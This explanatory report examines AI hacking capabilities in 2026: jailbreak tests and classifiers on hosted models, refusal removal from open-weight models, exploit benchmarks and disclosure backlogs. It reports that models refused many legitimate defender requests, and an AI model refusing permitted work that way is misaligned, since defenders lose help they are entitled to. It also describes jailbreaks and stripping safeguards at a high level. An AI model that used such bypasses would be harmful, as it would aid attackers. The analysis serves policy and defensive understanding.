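Other tests involved jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. One of Anthropic's partners tried 30 publicly known techniques on Fable 5, and the model did not comply with any harmful cyber request. However, the partner made each request in a single message, and real attacks usually take many. Anthropic also offered outsiders rewards for a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests, but they did not find one in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test.

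Universal jailbreaks matter especially for non-experts, who are unlikely to invent one but can copy one, as script kiddies copy exploits. BabidiGhost, for example, relied on other people's tools to suppress his agent's refusals. If a universal jailbreak became public, beginners could within a day get past safeguards that had required an expert's skill.

Three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government ordered restrictions on it and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique prompted the order. When the models returned on 1 July, Fable had a new classifier that Anthropic said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The technique may not have been universal, so the earlier tests for universal jailbreaks could have been accurate. But the episode shows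 that a model can pass such a test and still have a weakness serious enough for a government to intervene.

If a classifier blocked 99% of attempts to misuse a model, a user who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. They would also leave about 99 flags on their account, which is why a developer needs monitoring as well as a good classifier.

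OpenAI uses its own models to search for universal jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, it spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a type of AI processor, and also hired outside experts. The company accepts that no test can cover every setting or every multi-stage attack, so it has a process for quickly reproducing and fixing new jailbreaks.

Hosted models have an advantage over most software because a developer can improve a classifier and apply it to every user of the service at once. By contrast, millions of PHP servers stayed vulnerable after the php2shell fix because their owners had to install it themselves. A copied jailbreak may therefore suddenly stop working, and a beginner would not know how to repair it.

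### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Attackers can also try to pass as someone the developer trusts. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that several members of a private online chat group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They had reportedly used information from a data breach at another company.

The case exposes a weakness of vetted access. Anthropic offers models with fewer restrictions to trusted users, so an outsider who gets in faces fewer obstacles than an ordinary user of the public version. As Anthropic extends access from 50 organisations to hundreds, there are also more employees, passwords and suppliers that someone could exploit. One person with access can share it with others who lack the skill to get in themselves, though the incident does not show that a typical beginner could get in.

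OpenAI's security keys and approved networks address this risk, and Anthropic can search the traffic it retains for signs of misuse. Neither measure helps much if a vetted user misuses the model or runs an exploit for a friend. Monitoring may catch them, but it would have to distinguish the misuse from legitimate work that looks almost identical.

Ordinary accounts are easier to get. The OALABS attacker used someone else's agent, and ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* links to a report that criminals resell discounted AI access on underground forums. If a stolen or resold account is banned, the attacker may need to do little more than buy another. The ban can still interrupt an attack, as it did when BabidiGhost's supplier cut him off.

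### Whether delay and traceability are enough

Supporters do not claim that safeguards stop everyone. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and wants the remaining ones to take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Hacktron argues that attackers who use vetted access leave a trail, which would make the risk of being caught a second deterrent.

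This reasoning works well for people who are somewhat curious but not very determined. Someone who uses their own account and bank card, gets refused and then receives a warning will often give up. Safeguards may also protect companies from large campaigns, because thousands of similar attacks leave a clearer pattern than one.

Logs are less of a deterrent to criminals who don't think about the risk of being identified. Two of the attackers in the known cases asked Claude to improve their CVs during their campaigns, so they were evidently not deterred by the possibility that somebody would read the logs. Such carelessness makes attackers easier to identify, but their victims have already lost their data by the time that happens. An arrest may also be difficult if the attacker is in another country, as investigators believe both of these men were.

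Traceability also deters an attacker less if they use a stolen account, because the records lead first to the account's owner. Investigators can still learn a lot from the requests. Refusals depend least on fear of arrest, because they stop an attack even if the developer doesn't know who is behind it.

Much of the burden of refusals falls on honest researchers. Axios reported in August that the leading models were frequently refusing requests from many defenders. Even vetted users met refusals, since GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused more than 40% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. Refusals are most harmful in an emergency, as Hugging Face found after its July break-in.

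OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, but only Daybreak Red users benefit. Defenders with Daybreak Blue can still expect refusals for nearly all requests like those in the test. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports researchers' complaints that the limits on Blue disadvantage them against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

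The complaint is strongest for common website flaws, which Hacktron considers largely solved for open-weight models. A refusal there hinders the defender, while the attacker uses another model. For harder work, the safeguards may deny the attacker help they can't easily get elsewhere. In Hacktron's php2shell test, only the hosted models succeeded, so a non-expert who wanted a working exploit would still have needed a model whose developer could refuse the request.

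## Open-weight models and how far they trail

Refusals, bans and identity checks work on hosted models because every request passes through the developer's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a machine the developer cannot access. The developer then cannot check requests, ban accounts or take the model back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, warns that releasing a dangerous model this way creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse.

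A downloaded model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but someone with the right skills can remove them by altering the model. Only one person has to do this, because everyone else can download the altered copy. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

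The original refusals may also have gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai's previous model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the newer model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests and never worked on Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, which does not, found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2.

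### From failure to working exploits

In 2025, the security company Forescout tested 50 models on finding and exploiting flaws, and all 16 open-weight ones did badly. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* quotes Forescout's researchers as calling the open-weight models "unsuitable even for basic vulnerability research".

A year later, an open-weight model could sometimes complete an attack on a whole practice network. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step simulated attack called The Last Ones. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models. It was much weaker at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it never gained full control, while the best models did so for 20 on average.

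GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, closed part of that gap. In Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, ExploitBench, it produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April, produced 56, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. However, GPT-6 Astra's score fell sharply when OpenAI rebuilt this benchmark with newer flaws, so the near tie may overstate GLM-5.3's skill.

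GLM-5.3 also did better than earlier open-weight models on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of the 13 multi-stage scenarios from the testing firm Irregular at least once.

### How many months behind

Researchers usually express the gap as the time between the release of a hosted model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. The length of this lag depends on the test used to compare the models.

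AISI tested open-weight models on 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest suit an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched one released five months earlier. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in the network result because it has fewer networks than tasks. In its 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months.

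Lyptus Research measured models by how long their tasks would take a human expert. It estimates that open-weight models trail the best hosted models by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of task the best models can handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long as the best hosted models can.

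The research group Epoch AI has published two estimates of how far open-weight models trail. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber skill, on which GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model. The group also found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability.

| Source | Open-weight models | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
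| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open-weight models in general | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber skill | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |

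The estimates are close, considering how different the tests are. But using a different test can easily change the estimate by two or three months, so only AISI's own comparison with 2025 shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

Open-weight models may trail further in hacking than in general ability because their developers train them on the answers of hosted models. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on output from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's classifiers would have kept most exploit-writing out of that output, so Kimi K3 could have learned general skills without the dangerous ones. If so, safeguards on hosted models also delay hacking ability in open-weight models. But developers can also teach these skills directly. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new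 model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in what models can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes AISI's December test on a simulated research company, whose network had no planted route for the attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only a few months before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time. The test had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, but Sol faced the same network.

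A non-expert probably can't get GPT-6 Cyber or an unrestricted Mythos, so the best hosted model may be the wrong comparison for them. They are limited to the strongest model that will do what they ask, and since August that may well be an open-weight one.

### Easy flaws and hard ones

The gap is smallest on easy tasks. In the AISLE test, all eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw when shown the code that contained it. But a test on vulnerable code alone can't measure false alarms, because a model that called everything vulnerable would pass.

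Open-weight models are also good at finding common website flaws. The Israeli company A Security built practice web applications, each with 14 planted flaws, and tested its own hacking agents on them using different models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five hosted models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security did not test Anthropic's models. It also gave the agents the leads to investigate, which removed much of the searching.

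The testing company Vals found a small difference between OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and a DeepSeek model in attacks on two simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol, with the access that vetted users get, reached about 81% of the goals and the DeepSeek model reached 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, which involved breaking into one company to get into another, GPT-6 Sol reached 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek reached 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol.

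The php2shell flaws were much harder. Hacktron gave five models an exploit that worked on one server and asked them to adapt it to another, which ran the software behind Wikipedia in a realistic set-up. The models could reach the second server only by sending it web requests.

| Model | Type | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Hosted | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
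| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hosted | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open-weight | Worked only on a local copy | Over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | Failed at the first step | Over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | Failed at the first step | Over 18 h | $120 |

This is one task on one target, and Hacktron reports only one result per model, so a second try might have ended differently. Hacktron also builds its own AI agent for finding flaws, which gives it a commercial interest in how people see such tests. But it says that open-weight models also needed constant help with other difficult exploits and almost never produced anything reliable.

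Another test the same autumn had a very different result. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM 5.3 access to fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page. It worked on all six Firefox releases they tried. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox*, a Russian account of the study, adds that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours and also relied on an unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered every time.

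The six successes are therefore less independent than they look. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed that flaw. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that a similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers spent around $100,000. Even so, an open-weight model found a new flaw in one of the world's best-tested programs and used it in a complete attack.

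Spending may explain part of the difference from Hacktron's test, where GLM 5.3 used about $26 worth of computing, but feedback probably matters too. Anyone can download the exact version of Firefox that millions of people use and test an exploit on it until it works. On Hacktron's server, the model had to infer from web responses what was going wrong. GLM 5.3 did build an exploit on its own copy. If this explanation is right, open-weight models are most dangerous to software that is identical on every machine, and servers with unusual configurations are safer for now.

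### What a non-expert would need to run one

The strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, reports that the smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, while a top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, which would take up 2,800 gigabytes. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of them at a time, which reduces calculation but not storage. Compressing the parameters can cut the storage needed by half or more, though the model may lose some quality.

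Few attackers need to buy the hardware, because they can rent it. The easiest way is to pay a company that already runs the model on its servers. That company can monitor its customers and cut them off, as BabidiGhost's supplier did. But several companies may offer the same open-weight model, so a banned user can switch to another company. Users who rent only the processors and run the model themselves are harder to monitor. Running it themselves takes some technical knowledge, though a chatbot can explain most of it.

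Open-weight models have low running costs. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Anthropic models they roughly matched in performance.

How much skill the user needs is less clear, because experts ran all of these tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 Flash combined two known flaws into a Chrome exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of computing, at a cost of $20.40, and 20 minutes of human attention. But that attention came from a security researcher who knew which flaws to suggest and what to do when the model got stuck, and a beginner could spend a week on the same problem without working out either.

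### Ways to limit the risk

Developers of open-weight models have to rely on what they do before release. They could filter material such as exploits and descriptions of how attacks work out of the training data. This would probably help less with hacking than with subjects that depend on rare facts. Mythos Preview's skill came from general gains in coding and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model. An agent can also read about attacks online while it works. Leaving out special training in finding vulnerabilities would be simpler, but it would also make the model less useful to defenders.

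AISI says that people with access to a model's parameters can often easily reverse today's refusal training. Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent this by making attempts to remove the refusals fail or damage the model's other abilities. It would have to withstand every attempt for as long as copies exist, because the developer can't update a model that people have already downloaded. Even perfect tamper resistance would only preserve the refusals a model already has, and GLM-5.2 did not refuse to develop exploits in CAISI's test.

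Governments can test a model before its parameters are published. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July 2026, when Moonshot offered the model only as a hosted service and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. Such a test gives defenders a warning, but it prevents harm only if the developer is willing to delay publication or change the model. It may also underestimate the danger, since users can later retrain the model or build better tools around it. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimated the capabilities of the open-weight models it tested.

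Delaying a release gives software makers more time to fix flaws. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters at first and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, Axios reported in mid-August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay was short, and the parameters were public by September. A longer delay would help more, but only until another developer released an equally strong model.

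The lag also gives defenders time, even if no developer chooses to wait. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's participants used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. However, the Firefox experiment shows that a published fix can help an attacker until users install it.

### The case for open-weight models

For many defenders, an open-weight model is the only strong model they can get that will do what they need. Vetted access can be slow to arrive, as Daniel Stenberg found, and hosted models can refuse legitimate work, as Hugging Face found in July. An organisation can also run an open-weight model without sending its code to another company or worrying that the model will become unavailable, as Fable 5 did for more than two weeks in June 2026.

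Small organisations benefit from the low prices of open-weight models. In A Security's test, each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and between $9.54 and $31.85 with the hosted models, although these figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned lead more often than the other models. This is a bigger problem for defenders, who may have permission to test only one system, than for attackers, who have no such limits.

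Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defence scales well because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Both points seem right, but for different defenders. A company like Hugging Face has the staff to set up a model and act on its findings, while a hospital with old software may get little from the same model.

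The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks people exaggerated the danger. In early October he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, that its parameters had been public for over a month, and that there was little evidence of any change. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. After the php2shell disclosure and several other serious flaws that month, he largely stood by this but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

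Those disclosures are weak evidence against Lambert, since the researcher who found the php2shell flaws used a hosted model. But a quiet month does little to support him either, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims often discover break-ins months later. Lambert also points out that an attacker with the Firefox exploit must still get people to visit a malicious web page. Criminals have been doing that for decades, so it is a smaller obstacle than writing the exploit used to be.

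## Whether flaws can be fixed before they are exploited

A head start over attackers who use open-weight models helps defenders only if people fix flaws in time and the fixes reach the machines that need them. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but several people still have to handle a fix before it protects anyone.

### From a report to an installed fix

wolfSSL is a free encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an exploit that forges certificates, the digital documents a browser checks to confirm that a website is genuine. An attacker could have used it to run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a fix exists. But a device is safe only once its maker has put the new version of the library into an update and the owner has installed it, and wolfSSL's developers control neither step.

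Other flaws go through similar stages, and AI helps more with the early ones.

| Stage | What AI speeds up | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Finding the flaw and describing it | Deciding which findings to send |
| Confirmation | Triggering the flaw on a test machine | Judging whether it matters in practice |
| Fix | Drafting and testing a change | Reviewing and approving the change |
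| Distribution | Preparing updates at some large companies | Every supplier has to issue its own update |
| Installation | Little so far | Owners have to install it and often restart |

Researchers usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days or until a fix is available. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that Anthropic's policy is also to wait 45 days after a fix before publishing the details. The wait gives owners time to install the update.

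The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that serious flaws found by Mythos took about two weeks to fix on average. That figure probably leaves out flaws that developers had not yet fixed, in which case the true average is longer.

OpenAI wants to automate the whole process. In its October run on the Linux kernel, the model also wrote the fixes. According to TechRadar, the researchers gave it the relevant source code and told it to follow the style of the nearby code and look for related mistakes. People then reviewed every fix. Review takes time, but a bad fix can break a working system or add a new flaw. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, warned in May that even trivial fixes carry some risk: "low chance is still not zero chance" (quoted by Kundu in *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated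 bug reports*).

### How a fix gives away the flaw

Suppose a fix adds one line that rejects messages longer than 500 bytes. Anyone who compares the code before and after can see that longer messages caused a problem and where in the code it occurred. The comparison is especially easy with open-source software, because the change is often public before users receive it. GLM 5.3 started from fixes of this kind when it built its Firefox exploit.

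Developers can describe a fix vaguely, but the changed code still reveals the flaw. They also can't count on hiding the fix among others. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports that each Linux release fixes around 2,000 catalogued flaws, which is too many for most people to read, but a model can sort through them. Mythos Preview picked out 40 promising flaws from a list of 100. A non-expert with a model that can interpret the fix would no longer need to understand it themselves.

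Faster fixes can make things worse for people who don't install them. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers advise treating an ordinary account on an out-of-date system as equivalent to root (full administrator access) if the attacker has good resources. Cheaper models will reduce the resources an attacker needs.

### Project Glasswing's backlog

By late May 2026, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they considered high or critical in severity. Some partners fixed theirs quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. These companies own the code, pay people to maintain it and send updates directly to their users.

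Open-source projects have been slower to fix flaws. Anthropic searches these projects for flaws with its own models and publishes the results on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the state of Anthropic's reports and the resulting fixes in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest figures, from 2 November.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
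|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, fixed more than 500 flaws in between, but reports arrived so much faster that the number without a known fix roughly tripled. The comparison is a little rough because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals and some of the newer reports may be false alarms.

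Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, the programme's most persistent critic, compared the findings Anthropic claimed with its ledger, a public list of findings it has reported or plans to report (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). In September, only 10.5% of the 26,153 claimed findings were on the ledger, and 0.8% were marked as fixed. In his November update, the ledger showed 217 fixes, only 15 more than two months earlier and about 0.6% of all findings (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

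These percentages understate how well maintainers are doing. Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw as a finding before anyone has checked it, and maintainers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. Of the flaws Anthropic had reported, 12% had a known fix in November, up from 6% in May. Even these figures are low, though many of the reports were recent.

The dashboard and the ledger also differed in November, when the dashboard showed 629 fixes and the ledger 217. Garrity had already criticised this gap in September. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, likewise thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger may lag because Anthropic withholds details for a while after a fix, but that would not explain why it gained so few fixes in two months. Neither count shows whether the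 fixes were installed, which decides whether an attack works.

Much of the delay happens before maintainers are told about a flaw. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through this route. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic told them. Other people may be finding the same flaws, including attackers.

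### How serious the flaws are

Garrity also compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers'. Of the findings both had rated, Claude marked 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers marked 51.3%. He concluded that the model exaggerates severity.

The gap exists partly because Anthropic prioritizes reporting the most serious findings, so nearly all the flaws in this comparison were initially rated high, compared with 27% of all open-source findings in May. Even so, maintainers downgraded more than four in ten of the flaws that Claude had rated as serious. The outside firms fell between Claude and the maintainers, confirming 62.4% of 1,752 such findings as high or critical.

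Maintainers know how people use their software, so they know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. They might also be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical. Either way, many of the flaws in the backlog would be of little use to an attacker, so the danger is smaller than the backlog's size suggests. A few could still be very useful, but nobody can tell which ones without checking.

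### OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws

The latest public count of fixes for the kernel flaws that OpenAI found in October appears to date from the end of its ten days of scanning and analysis.

| State after ten days | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Fixed in the main version of Linux | 61 |
| Fix prepared but not yet merged | 43 |
| Reported and under public discussion | 299 |

Linux's developers had patched the 61 flaws by the time OpenAI finished its analysis, so at least some of those fixes probably did not result from OpenAI's work. The figures are therefore probably not a reliable measure of how quickly the developers responded to OpenAI. The 61 and the 299 add up to 360, which is exactly how many of the 948 flaws were not new, according to the figures in International Business Times. If that is not a coincidence, other people had found more than a third of the flaws independently.

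That would be a big change from the years Ablon studied, when outsiders found about 6% of a private group's flaws in a typical year, though the two collections are too different to compare the figures directly. But Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that the kernel's documentation now also warns that several researchers find the same flaws with AI at about the same time, often on the same day. Keeping such a flaw secret for 90 days protects users less than it used to, since an attacker with a similar model could find it in the meantime.

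### What maintainers receive

The same overlap creates a lot of extra work. In May, Torvalds called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Developers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that they had already fixed the problem.

The Linux kernel has many paid developers, but other important projects may have only one or two volunteers. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt* gives Torvalds's view that floods of reports can burn those volunteers out, especially when the sender never answers questions. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

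Patch the Planet, which OpenAI started in June with Trail of Bits, is meant to leave less work for maintainers. Engineers first ask each project what help it wants. They then search for flaws with OpenAI's models, reproduce each flaw, remove duplicates, correct the severity ratings and write fixes. The maintainer decides whether to accept each fix.

The first round covered 19 projects. CyberMaterial reports that it produced 64 proposed changes and 51 filed issues in its first week. OpenAI counted hundreds of security issues and dozens of accepted fixes at the launch. More than 30 projects have since joined, according to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*. These numbers are small next to Glasswing's thousands of reports, but a report with a tested fix is much more useful to a tired volunteer than a report alone. The programme can grow only as fast as it finds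 engineers to do the checking.

By contrast, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner in October as a free service for important open-source projects. Projects request a scan, and their maintainers check the results themselves. By that month, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive all their reports at once.

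In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Daniel Stenberg writes that maintainer Max Dymond signed curl up in late October and that the first automated email arrived on 5 November. Infosecurity Magazine reports that curl received 45 vulnerability reports. Of the 34 that Stenberg had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low in severity. The outside firms had confirmed about 94% of the findings they checked, but they used a looser standard, counting a finding as real even if it duplicates another or the project is unlikely to fix it.

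Curl's experienced team can dismiss 19 false reports, but a project with one maintainer may not get through the list. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, which TNW (2026) describes as credits. The credits presumably pay for using Anthropic's models and not for maintainers' time, so they will help most where a model can do part of the checking.

Code owners who run the tools themselves may be fixing more flaws, as they don't have to wait for a stranger's report. CyberMaterial reports that human reviewers have marked about 70,000 findings from Codex Security, OpenAI's code scanner, as fixed since March, across more than 30,000 codebases. That is over 100 times as many as Anthropic's 629, though many were probably minor and the figure isn't limited to widely used software.

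### Torvalds's remark in November

On 8 November 2026, Linus Torvalds said that Alexei Starovoitov, the maintainer of BPF, had told him fixes were arriving faster than new reports. BPF is a part of the Linux kernel that lets users run small programs inside it after safety checks. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) quotes Torvalds as saying "we may be starting to see the tide starting to turn", though he thought most other areas had not reached that point.

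The claim concerns one part of the kernel and came without figures. Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* suggests why BPF might be ahead. A kernel developer had been using AI to review changes to BPF for some time, so some mistakes never got into the code and nobody had to report them later. Many of Starovoitov's fixes also come with a test that should catch the same mistake if it returns. Other parts of the kernel could copy both practices if someone had the time to do it.

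### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

The argument that defenders can stay ahead of attackers depends on flaws becoming scarcer. Each fix leaves fewer flaws to find in a program that otherwise stays the same. But real programs keep changing and gaining new flaws, so the outcome depends on how long each new flaw remains unfixed.

If developers add ten exploitable flaws a month to a program and each lasts two years, the program contains about 240 at any time. If AI helps them fix each flaw within a month, that number falls to about ten. A two-month-old version would also contain about ten flaws, but by now all of them would have published fixes that attackers could study. Quick repairs therefore help people who update promptly much more than people who don't.

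Browsers come closest to having their flaws fixed before attackers can exploit them. OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and developers fixed three within days of introducing them. Few attackers could have built and used an exploit in that time.

Another case from OpenAI suggests that the supply of flaws is limited and that different people find the same ones. OpenAI found a Firefox flaw during a safety test, and Mozilla fixed it in May, two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit there. OpenAI says the fix prompted the withdrawals, which would mean that one repair made the work of several expert teams unusable.

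But better models also find flaws that earlier ones missed. OpenAI's October run on Linux produced far more root exploits than its July run, despite the repairs in between. Stenberg had reported that new bugs in curl were slowly getting harder to find, but *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a release in October that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them significant enough to bring the release forward by a few weeks. If a program with curl's record still has discoverable flaws, few programs are likely to be free of them.

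Finding flaws helps old devices the least. A router whose maker has closed down will never get another fix, however many flaws researchers find. Linux's developers are also removing some drivers for old hardware, because they attract many security reports and have few users. Removing them protects other users, but anyone who still needs one may have to stay on an older kernel.

The length of the defenders' head start also matters. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was public by September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By Garrity's count, around 10% of Anthropic's findings had been reported to maintainers at about that point. GLM-5.3 may not be able to find the same flaws, but defenders of open-source software had made little use of their head start.

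Attackers do not seem to have benefited much from this backlog so far. Garrity says that almost none of the catalogued flaws from Glasswing are under attack. He also said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year, although Google's figures for January to August do show growth. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, is more pessimistic. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) quotes its warning that "attackers gain disproportionate benefit" because companies' routines for installing fixes were not designed for so many.

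Anthropic's prediction that defenders will gain in the end fits the evidence for browsers, and perhaps for BPF, where experienced teams find flaws early and can repair them quickly. The evidence for it is much weaker for small projects and for machines that nobody updates. Unskilled attackers can choose the easiest targets, so they will mostly attack these projects and machines.

### Protections that do not depend on finding every flaw

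Some defences work even if unknown flaws remain. Their value against a beginner depends on what the beginner already has. The table covers a beginner who already has a working local kernel exploit from a model or an accomplice.

| Protection | Does it stop a beginner with a local kernel exploit? |
|---|---|
| Automatic updates | Yes, if a fix exists and the machine is running it |
| Fewer services open to the internet | Yes, if the attacker has no other way in |
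| A second step at login | Yes, if a stolen password was the only way in |
| Least privilege | Not on that machine, but it limits what else they can reach |
| A separate virtual machine for each user | It usually confines them to that virtual machine |
| Memory-safe languages | Not once they have a working exploit |

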